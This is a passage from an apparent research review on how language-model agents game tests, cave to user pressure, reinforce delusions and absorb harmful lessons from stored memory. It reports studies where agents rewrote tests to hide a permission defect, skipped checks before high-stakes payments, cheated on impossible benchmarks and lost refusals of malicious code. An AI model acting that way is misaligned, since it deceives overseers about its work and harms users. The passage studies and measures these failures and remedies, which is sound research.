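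Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. A stronger model is better at finding and using shortcuts, but also at succeeding without them. In the checklist task and in *ImpossibleBench*, honest work could not earn a high score, so greater ability could only help a model cheat. In SpecBench, honest work could pass every test, and the gap included honest failures, which are more common in weaker models. The essay experiment measured the judge's leniency at least as much as the author's gaming.

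The effect of task difficulty depends on the same balance. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder puzzles, where a model needed the answer file more. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because cheating also requires some understanding of the code.

Among recent models, training seems to affect cheating more than general ability does. Across the 12 models in Roth and colleagues' main comparison, the rank correlation between hacking and winning without hacking is only about 0.2. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. When Hu and colleagues showed models ten programs from a cheating teammate, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the bypass in 85% of its submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. Those experiments involved a different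 kind of cheat, so the results don't show a steady decline, but greater ability did not make these models cheat more.

A low rate of copying is less reassuring in a weak model than in a capable one. Most of Hu and colleagues' smaller open models copied almost nothing, but the researchers note that some may have been unable to recognise or use the bypass.

### Which remedies worked

Several of the studies tested ways to reduce gaming. The table shows how often agents cheated with and without each change.

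| Change | Study | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using the public answers | Chen and colleagues | 100% | 8.3% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, GPT-5, short tasks | Zhong and colleagues | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, GPT-5, large codebases | Zhong and colleagues | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, o3 | Zhong and colleagues | 49% | 12% |
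| Teammate's warning about an unlabelled cheat | Vaid | 64% | 21% |

Clear instructions are easy to give and often effective, but they worked much less well on large codebases than on short tasks. In Zhong and colleagues' short tasks, the loosest instruction was to pass all the tests, and the strictest was to stop if a test contradicted the specification. Roth and colleagues also found that an explicit ban reduced hacking but did not end it.

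The option to stop gives the model an alternative to failing again or cheating. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the two OpenAI models. It also seems to fail easily once a record contains successful cheats. Vaid's agents had both a ban on cheating and an option to stop, and nearly all of them still cheated after seeing an accepted cheat.

Warnings worked better before the software had accepted a cheat. When a teammate's message named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 20% of agents copied a cheat that carried no verdict, but 82% copied one that the software had already accepted. The same kind of warning had no effect when it appeared as a note in the record of submissions. With no verdicts and one cheater among six teammates, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheats from 61 to 12 out of 80, and a second reduced it to 2.

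Removing the shortcut avoids relying on the model not to use it. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also reduced honest success. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and preserved honest success, but other forms of cheating remained possible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in single tasks without repeated scoring, a more secure environment cut exploits from about 6.5% to 0.8% of cases with no loss of correct answers.

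Review catches some of the remaining cheats. When Hu and colleagues asked coders to check whether their own programs really solved the problem, every model delivered fewer cheats, but most still delivered some. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats but also wrongly rejected some honest programs. Most of these reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that a program had passed the tests, so a reviewer probably shouldn't see the score it is meant to check. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of cheats in short tasks but only 42% to 65% in large codebases.

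Retraining can also prepare a model for misleading scores. *COBALT* reports that adding false test results to the training examples made models more likely to keep a correct program when a test wrongly rejected it, though some models still changed it.

An independent measure of success can reveal when a score has stopped being useful. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated research loop for improving a 30-billion-parameter model. In early rounds, the loop worked on whatever scored lowest on an internal measure. Later changes drove the internal score to record highs, while results on an external target stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The loop then gave less weight to the area it had been targeting. The internal score for that area fell but the external result did not, which allowed the loop to detect its mistake.

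## Do users' objections correct a model or make it give in?

In most conversations, the user's next message is the closest thing to a score. An objection may contain evidence or only displeasure. Suppose an assistant tells a team leader that a colleague's missed deadline doesn't prove bad intent. The assistant should change its view if the leader then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits holding back work on purpose, but not if the leader only insists that the assistant take their side.

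A simple count of reversals mixes these two cases. Let e be the share of objections that contain good evidence, h the chance that the model changes its answer when they do, and f the chance that it changes when they don't. The overall reversal rate is

e · h + (1 − e) · f

If half of all objections contain evidence, a model with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1 reverses itself after 50% of objections. A model that decides by coin toss, regardless of what the user said, has the same reversal rate.

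### Measuring firmness and openness separately

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026), the source of the deadline example, tests for both kinds of error. In each of its 500 scenarios, a simulated user sends five messages and adapts them to the assistant's replies. A judge model then scores the whole conversation and lists the rules the assistant broke. An assistant breaks the "resist pressure" rule if it abandons a supported position without new facts or reasons, and the "update with evidence" rule if it keeps its position when new facts or reasons call for a change. Other rules cover faults such as undeserved praise and uneven treatment of evidence.

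The eight models tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, the models gave in to pressure in 33% of these scenarios. The judge found no cases where a model failed to update its position when given evidence.

These models therefore seem to err by yielding too easily rather than by being stubborn. But the evidence that they are open to correction is limited. Only 55 scenarios target the updating rule, and when Pulipaka and colleagues ran them with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, its first answer was often already correct, so it had nothing to change in response to the new evidence. The models also probably gave in more often than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that a DeepSeek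 model failed.

### What a count of reversals misses

Pulipaka and colleagues used the same 55 scenarios to check an older test, SYCON Bench, which counts how often a model changes sides. By that count, GPT-5.6 Luna changed sides in 25 conversations, but in 14 of them it had correctly revised its view in response to new evidence, and these would have been wrongly treated as faults. The new judge found faults in 20 of the 55 conversations. Counting reversals would have missed nine of these, because the model accommodated the user throughout without changing sides.

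In SycEval, another older test, a model answers questions in mathematics and medicine and then receives objections to its answers. The test counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, including corrections. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated it on 400 questions, with Gemini 3.8 Flash grading the answers. The test flagged 40 cases, but their own judge classified 20 of them as not sycophantic. The researchers read those 20 and found nine valid corrections and 11 cases in which the model had kept a correct answer but Gemini had misread it. When GPT-4o graded the same answers, the test flagged 93 cases.

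The comparison relies on the new judge, which also makes mistakes. On unseen conversations, it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

### Corrective and corrupting reversals

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether each reversal moved the model toward that answer (a corrective reversal) or away from it (a corrupting one). *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, did this with nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as judging whether a text was toxic or machine-written.

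A scripted user challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. Depending on the condition, the user expressed mild doubt, argued for the opposite verdict, cited an expert or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In another condition, a different language model wrote each challenge in response to the conversation so far. As a control, the researchers repeated the question or made trivial edits to the prompt, and only 2% to 9% of verdicts changed.

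Under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of the reversals were corrupting, compared with 70% under adaptive pressure. Significantly more than half of the reversals were corrective in only three of the 60 combinations of dataset, rating scale and type of pressure examined.

These figures show that pressure made the judges less accurate, but not that they gave up right and wrong verdicts equally readily. Suppose a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts starts out right on a share a of the items. It abandons a right verdict with probability f_R and a wrong one with probability f_W. The corrupting share of its reversals is then

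a · f_R / (a · f_R + (1 − a) · f_W)

*Jagged Judges* concludes that sycophancy consistently overpowers accurate reassessment, but the corrupting share alone can't establish that, because it also depends on the judge's initial accuracy. If the judge starts at 60% accuracy, a corrupting share of 60% means it abandons right and wrong verdicts at the same rate. If it starts at 80%, the same share means it is 2.7 times as likely to abandon a wrong verdict as a right one. It still becomes less accurate, because it started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

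The challenger always opposed the first verdict, whether or not that verdict was right. A content-moderation model would face similar objections if everyone it ruled against appealed to it. If people appealed mainly when they had a good case, more of its reversals would correct mistakes.

The researchers had also selected borderline items. On an unselected sample from one dataset, scripted pressure changed verdicts less often than on the borderline items, by 5 to 13 percentage points, while adaptive pressure changed them about as often.

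### Twenty-five turns with a mistaken user

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models hold a correct position when a user keeps disputing it. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, who sincerely believed something false, never conceded and had to add a new argument in every message. For example, one user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and held that position for several turns, but agreed with the user at turn 12.

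Each model received 100 questions that contained a false factual premise and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. Each conversation ended after 25 turns or when the model collapsed, meaning it asserted the false belief in its own voice as a general truth. The first turn contained only the question, so "by turn 5" means after at most four challenges.

| Model | False premise, by turn 5 | False premise, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
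|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | 57% | 88% | 25% | 62% |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 57% | 90% | 17% | 44% |
| Olmo-3-7B Base | 68% | 77% | 5% | 8% |

The figures include questions on which the model didn't state the correct position before any pressure. For false premises, this happened on 2% to 8% of questions for the four commercial models and 37% to 52% for the small Olmo models. The Olmo base model often repeated a fixed reply, so its low rates for stereotypes don't show that it resisted pressure.

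Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

The definition of collapse is strict, so many lesser failures don't appear in the table. In 35 of the false-premise conversations, GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed, but in 21 of those 35 it stopped stating the correct fact at some point and mostly went along with the user or gave up its defence. Gemini gave discriminatory advice in 41 of the stereotype conversations, including 16 in which it never asserted the stereotype.

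By turn 5, DeepSeek had given in on 50% of the false-premise questions when Claude wrote challenges that responded to its replies, compared with 20% when the challenges followed a fixed script. Changing the randomness of DeepSeek's output made almost no difference.

Appeals to emotion weakened the models' positions most often. In the false-premise conversations, a model's position became weaker after 80% of the messages in which the user felt hurt or dismissed, 39% of those that cited a trusted source and 25% of plain disagreements. Unlike a cited source, a user's hurt feelings don't even resemble evidence about the disputed claim. However, Claude chose when to use each tactic, so it may have appealed to emotion when the model's position was already weakening.

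Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning that four of the models produced before they gave in. The correct position still appeared in 50% to 89% of the reasoning traces they analysed, depending on the model and type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning included a statement that agreeing would be a lie and a plan to add a corrective note, but the note was missing from the reply.

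Tang and colleagues conclude that the models choose to please the user. The traces show that ignorance can't explain most of the collapses, but they don't prove the motive. A model may mention the correct fact in its trace while rejecting it, and written reasoning may leave out what determined the reply. The gap between trace and reply resembles the one in the bandit experiments, where a model calculated the best choice and then made a different one.

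A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on *SPINE* if its first answers were right. The test therefore measures f, the rate of giving in without evidence, but doesn't show whether a model that gives in less often has also become less likely to accept corrections backed by evidence.

### Does a longer conversation make a model weaker?

Collapse rates rose with the number of turns for every model, but these rates are cumulative, so they can't fall. A better measure is the chance that a model that hasn't yet collapsed will do so in the next few turns.

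On false premises, GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rates by turns 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 were 25%, 45%, 53%, 58% and 65%. After turn 5, 75 of the 100 conversations remained, and 20 of them collapsed by turn 10, which is 27%. The same calculation for each five-turn block gives these results:

| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
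| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |

For GPT-5.6 Terra, the risk of collapse was about the same in the first two blocks of turns and lower afterward. More turns gave the user more chances to succeed, so the rise from 25% to 65% doesn't show that the model grew weaker. A test that stops after five turns misses most of the eventual collapses.

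The falling risk doesn't show that the model grew stronger either. Its weakest answers collapse early, so the later blocks contain mostly the questions on which it is hardest to move. This sorting can lower the overall risk even if the risk doesn't fall on any single question, and it could hide a real weakening on some. The later figures are also rough, since Terra's last three come from eight, five and seven collapses.

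Sorting can't explain Gemini's jump from 51% to 86%, because it can only push the overall risk down. The first block has one turn without pressure and includes six questions that Gemini got wrong from the start, but adjusting for both raises that block's risk only to about 56%. Something about these conversations must have made collapse more likely after turn 5. Gemini may have become less resistant to pressure, or the simulated user may have found better arguments. An experimenter could separate these explanations by presenting the same challenge to the same model early and late in a conversation about one question.

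In *Jagged Judges*, models abandoned more of their original verdicts when the user adapted the pressure than when the user repeated a single mild tactic. With the repeated tactic, models kept about 80% of their verdicts after ten turns, and almost all of the losses came in the first two. Under adaptive pressure, the first challenge overturned about 20% of verdicts and each later one overturned an average of about 5% of those that remained, so models kept about 50% after ten turns.

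Pulipaka and colleagues argue from weak evidence that sycophancy builds over turns. Their evidence is that 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply, but so did four-fifths of all replies, and a model can't abandon a position before it has taken one.

### What accumulates about the user

A model can become more agreeable even if nobody objects to its answers. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students spend two weeks asking a GPT 4.1 Mini chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each.

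The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They had adapted these from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. GPT-4o marked a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample. Each model answered without any context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short profile of the student drawn from that history. The table shows the estimated changes in percentage points:

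| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The same model answered the same questions each time, so the context must have caused the differences. The students had not commented on these answers, so the record alone entrenched the behaviour.

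Much of the effect of the full history was unrelated to the student. Jain and colleagues also gave the models artificial conversations of the same length about facts and writing tasks, with no personal details. These raised the sycophancy rate by 9 points for Gemini, 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 15 for Llama. Real histories therefore added only about 3 points for Gemini and nothing for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced nonsense in many long contexts, which the researchers had to exclude. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

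The profiles had a much larger effect on three of the models, but they came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. A run with the same instruction and an irrelevant profile would test that.

The researchers also studied whether models mirrored students' political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their views, from 1 to 4. Adding the history alone did not significantly change the ratings.

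Mirroring increased only when the model could work out the student's views. Jain and colleagues asked each model to describe the student's politics and had the student rate the description's accuracy. Claude's descriptions were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. The models' explanations matched the student's views more closely when the description was very accurate than when the model could not infer any views. The difference was about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

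Agreement and mirroring therefore need different remedies. Removing political details from a history might reduce mirroring but would do little about agreement caused by the history's length or by an instruction to personalise. The model's role may also matter. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgment and debate, and found that the effect of personalisation on a model's independence depended on its role.

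### Conversations that reinforce false beliefs

In some very long conversations, users have come to believe that a chatbot is conscious or that they have made a world-changing discovery, and the chatbot has encouraged them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of such conversations from 18 people to a range of models. Each model read the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The researchers could add more of the earlier conversation while keeping the user's latest message the same, which *SPINE* does not do.

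With 350 earlier messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, 100 additional messages increased delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and replies that claimed a relationship with the user by about 6. These estimates account for how often the chatbot had behaved the same way earlier in the conversation. The effect on sycophantic replies, such as those that exaggerate the importance of a user's ideas, was indistinguishable from zero.

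This is better evidence that a long history can weaken a model than a cumulative collapse rate is, though only in some respects. The added messages differed in content as well as number, and the test did not compare them with neutral text of the same length. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the conversations with and without them may also have differed in other ways.

Newer models were not consistently better. Among OpenAI's models, the share of delusional replies rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Every model's rate was below the 86.2% in the original transcripts, but the researchers had chosen those transcripts because they contained harmful behaviour. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, gave far fewer delusional ones when it answered the same messages again.

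Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, examined who keeps such conversations going, using 390,447 messages from 19 people and their chatbots. They modelled the probability p that a message endorses a delusion as

logit(p) = α + Σₘ βₘ zₘ

where α sets the base rate for the speaker. For each message, the sum covers two sources of influence m, the speaker's own earlier messages and the other party's. Each earlier delusional message raises zₘ, which then decays over later turns, and βₘ sets the strength of the influence.

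A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker immediate effect on its later ones, but that effect took 2.5 turns to halve. Because these effects accumulated, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, at 1.09 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.38 for its influence on the user and 0.24 for the user's influence on it.

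This pattern fits the experiments in which models stuck to their own visible answers, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot's earlier messages caused the later ones. The statistical model allows for differences between people, but not explicitly for differences between one person's conversations. If a user spends one evening on a delusion and another on recipes, the chatbot's delusional messages will cluster even if none of them influences the next. The estimates also may not apply to ordinary users, because the people in the study had suffered severe delusions.

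*AI Psychosis* (2026) likewise reports that delusion-related language increased as conversations went on, and that chatbots rarely offered evidence against users' beliefs.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character. In one conversation, a user kept rejecting Qwen's answers about whether it was conscious. Qwen moved away from its usual character and began to support the user's delusions. When the researchers limited that movement and reran the conversation, Qwen gave more cautious answers and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. This is a single example, but it suggests that a developer may be able to reduce the effect of a harmful conversation history without deleting it.

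### Making models firmer without making them cold

Instructions can also make a model much less likely to give in to pressure. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the eight models to put accuracy first, the average rate of giving in fell from 33% to 5%. The overall sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

But the models also became colder. In 110 other scenarios, the judge checked whether the models acknowledged and accurately described what users had said about their feelings and circumstances, and whether they respected users' choices. Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%, increases that a test of sycophancy alone would not have detected.

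A longer prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth avoided most of it. The prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more on all four models tested, to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra. None of the four failed more than two of the 110 other scenarios. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

The accuracy instruction did not make any model break the rule about updating with evidence. That is encouraging, but a harder test would use more cases where the model starts out wrong and the user is right.

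## What happens when lessons are stored and used in later sessions?

An agent with persistent memory carries part of its record into later sessions, where its task may be quite different. Researchers call agents that improve this way "self-evolving".

### How a lesson outlives its context

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a separate study from SpecBench, set out the basic loop. After a task, the agent has its attempt τ and some feedback r. It condenses the two into a short entry E and adds this to a memory M = {E₁, …, Eₙ}. When a new task x arrives, the software retrieves the entries that seem relevant, M(x), and the model answers with both in its context:

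y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

An entry may be a rule ("run the tests before submitting"), a case (a past attempt with its rating) or a skill (a program or procedure the agent can reuse).

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how a good lesson can later mislead an agent. Coding agents worked on small functions that disagreed with their tests. The functions were correct, and the agents could not edit them. The tests were out of date because the functions' behaviour had been deliberately changed in a new release, so the right repair was to update the tests. After several such repairs, an agent would often write itself a note that the code was frozen and "when a test disagrees, update the test".

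In a later session, the frozen code was a permission check that gave an unknown role an administrator's rights. This time the test was correct, and the agent should have left it failing and reported the problem. Across five Claude models, agents with notes hid the defect in 33 of 60 runs, compared with none of 15 runs without memory. In 30 of the 33, the agent rewrote the test to require that an unknown role be allowed to delete things, so the test would fail if a developer later fixed the permission check.

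Nobody had rewarded these agents for cheating. Their notes no longer recorded that the first repair was right only because the test was out of date.

Liang and colleagues express this loss in terms of scope. They write sc(H) for the situations in which the lesson from a history H is justified, and sc(m) for the situations that the wording of the memory m covers. The agent overgeneralises when writing the memory if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). It overgeneralises when reading the memory if it applies the lesson in situations outside both. Suppose acting without a check is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in all others. An agent that follows its memory exactly does no harm if the memory mentions c₀, but if the memory omits c₀, the agent does harm with probability P(x ≠ c₀), where x is the context of the new task. That is 90% of the time if one task in ten occurs in c₀.

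### Notes and transcripts

Liang and colleagues also gave some agents the raw transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. Across 50 broken safeguards like the permission check, Claude Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 82% of runs with notes, 1% with transcripts and 3% with no memory. Notes did more harm than transcripts in all five models.

As noted earlier, short descriptions of failed attempts reduce replay. But a summary that helps a model retry the same task can also turn a one-off repair into a general procedure, which does harm when the task changes. In Vaid's experiments, notes passed to a new agent transferred little of the tendency to cheat, perhaps because they did not present the cheat as a procedure.

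A second experiment began with 20 low-stakes chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore, wrote a note, and later faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. With transcripts, the rates were between 10% and 60%.

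Part of this could be a reasonable misunderstanding, since a user who says "you don't need to keep asking me" might mean it generally. But a misunderstanding does not explain why the agent skipped safety checks it could have run itself without disturbing anyone. Sonnet skipped the check in 66% of the coding tasks where such a check was possible, and in 72% when the user had asked only for speed during the original chore.

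These rates can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents fail, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke harm and loaded the note into every session, whereas a retrieval system might have left it out as irrelevant. The experiments do show that the memory caused the difference in behaviour, since the same models faced the same tasks with and without it.

The effect varied among the newest models. On *ImpossibleBench*, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, notes from legitimate test repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

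### Less refusal after harmless work

Memories of ordinary work can also make an agent more willing to follow harmful instructions. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve real software problems for three rounds and store the strategies that had worked. They then asked it to write malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the memory to 54.4% with it. By an automated judge's estimate, the share of requests that produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the memory, the agent neither refused nor fully succeeded.

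The prompt changed as well as the memory. The second prompt was much longer and encouraged the agent to use what it had learned from past successes, and either difference might have weakened its refusals.

Zhao and colleagues ran a control for length. Their agents built up memories only from harmless tasks, then received harmful ones. In the control runs, the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows how often five models carried out harmful tasks in a web browser:

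| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length therefore explains little of the increase. In a related experiment with fixed memories, harmful compliance rose in all seven models, on all three sets of tasks. Retrieving more entries at a time raised it further, even though each entry was harmless. When agents kept adding to their memories as they worked, the rate of harmful compliance rose early and never returned to its starting level.

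Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. Most of the memories described how to carry out a task and didn't mention when to refuse. But in 18% to 39% of the changed cases on household tasks, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. Those agents may have become better at completing the task without becoming more willing to do harm.

The feedback in these experiments could not have corrected the fault, because the agents had stored only harmless tasks and their records contained no examples of instructions they should refuse.

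### Shortcuts learned from success

In another set of experiments, Shao and colleagues gave agents records in which a bad shortcut had earned good ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had worked well for earlier patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended them to a patient who had been shot.

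Averaged over seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agents made unsafe choices in about 72% of cases with the records and in none without them. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the automated judge assessed whether the agent's memory had led it to an inappropriate decision, which could hardly happen in a run without any memory. Because the records were written by hand, the results also show how models use misleading experience, but not how often they would collect it.

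In a longer simulation, the record developed on its own as a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 requests and a simulated customer rated each reply. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten other requests. Its unsafe rate was stable until round 60, then rose sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then came to favour refunds regardless of what the customer had asked.

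The sequence resembles a bandit learner happening to try an option that gets higher ratings than it deserves. Before that refund, the agent had no evidence that giving money away would earn approval. But ten test requests give only a rough curve, and this was a single simulation. The paper also includes instructions for a simulated customer who gives a sales agent a high rating only if it lies about the product, so at least some of the ratings in this line of work were designed to reward the misbehaviour.

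Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied a lesson that was correct for easy problems and wrong for hard ones. For each mathematics problem, a model could write code, which lost it 0.7 points, or reason without code, which lost it 0.2. The model received up to five easy problems, which it could solve without code, and then a hard one. Some versions of the model had extra training to use code, with either DPO or GRPO, two standard methods.

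| Model | Code use, no easy problems first | Code use after five rounds | Accuracy, no easy problems first | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

In the last row, experience with easy problems more than cancelled the effect of the extra training. Whether avoiding code was a mistake depends on the reward R for a correct answer. Using code takes an extra 0.5 points off the score, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/R. Han and colleagues state that a hard problem was worth 5 points, which makes the threshold 10 percentage points. But the paper's example prompt, which contains a hard problem, offers only 1.2 points, which raises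 the threshold to 42 percentage points. A model that followed this prompt had a good reason to avoid code, but that reason did not grow stronger from round to round. Accuracy still fell, by 13 to 14 percentage points in the two retrained versions.

A group experiment shows more clearly how early results can push behaviour in either direction. In each of three rounds, eight copies of Qwen3-8B each decided whether to invest in a shared pool. If enough of them invested, everyone's money grew by 20%, including that of agents who hadn't invested. Otherwise, the investors lost 20%. Han and colleagues called investing "collusion" and trained some versions of the model against it. When four investors were needed, this training cut the initial investment rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO.

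When success required only two or four investors, early successes led more agents to invest in later rounds. When it required six or eight, early failures lowered the rate of investing, often to almost zero. The same kind of record therefore strengthened or weakened the unwanted behaviour, depending on whether the behaviour had succeeded.

Self-interest alone does not explain the spread. In one run with a threshold of four, the number of investors went from five to seven to eight. Once five agents are investing, a sixth gains nothing by joining, because everyone already receives the 20%. The later investors seem to have copied what had worked, or guarded against others dropping out. The prompt never mentioned collusion, and investing benefited the whole group, so this is only a loose model of harmful behaviour.

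In a third set-up, eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number that some were assigned to raise and others to lower. The untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 mini increasingly made proposals that went against their side. A DPO-trained version of Qwen stayed consistent throughout, which counts against Han and colleagues' general conclusion that such training offers little protection.

### Prejudice in users' remarks

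Memory can also store opinions that users mention in passing. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 100 exam questions in a row. A second model rewrote up to 30% of the questions to include a prejudiced remark, framed as a frustrating experience, patronising concern or a supposed statistical fact. For example, before asking an unrelated question, a user might complain about an older colleague who couldn't learn new software. The exchanges went into one of three memory systems.

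Every 20 questions, the researchers paused to test the agent on decisions such as predicting a salary. The people in each comparison differed only in one attribute, such as age or race, and the agent gave each a score from 0 to 100. For an attribute with K groups, the bias measure is

GBV = √( (1/K) Σₖ (s̄ₖ − s̄)² )

where s̄ₖ is group k's average score and s̄ is the average of the group averages. If two groups average 70 and 60, the measure is 5.

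The measure rose over the conversation for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next, and much less for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It also changed little for the small Llama-3.2-3B, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker ability to learn from context. A model with a flat curve can still be biased. In scenarios about credit and trust, Gemini gave people with high incomes an average score of 93 and people with low incomes 33 before any questions, and this bias persisted instead of growing.

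Prejudiced remarks about one attribute also seemed to affect bias about others. When the remarks concerned a single attribute, 70% of the measures for the remaining attributes were higher after 80 questions than at the start. About half would rise by chance. Ma and colleagues did not compare these scores with scores after 80 neutral questions, so merely having a memory may account for some of the increase. Remarks about age, however, often reduced other biases.

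Of the two remedies, a fixed instruction to ignore prejudice had the smaller effect. With one memory system, it reduced the rise in DeepSeek's bias only from 2.31 to 2.21 points, partly because the model sometimes overcompensated in favour of disadvantaged groups. The other remedy used a separate model, with no memory of its own, to attach a warning to biased entries, so it depended on that model's ability to recognise prejudice. When DeepSeek wrote the warnings, a rise of 5.65 points under another memory system shrank to 2.55, but when the small Llama model wrote them, the rise grew to 6.25.

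These users were not commenting on the agent's answers, so the experiment tested stored remarks rather than feedback. It is still relevant because a memory system that saves users' objections will also save the opinions that come with them.

### More tasks completed, and more faults

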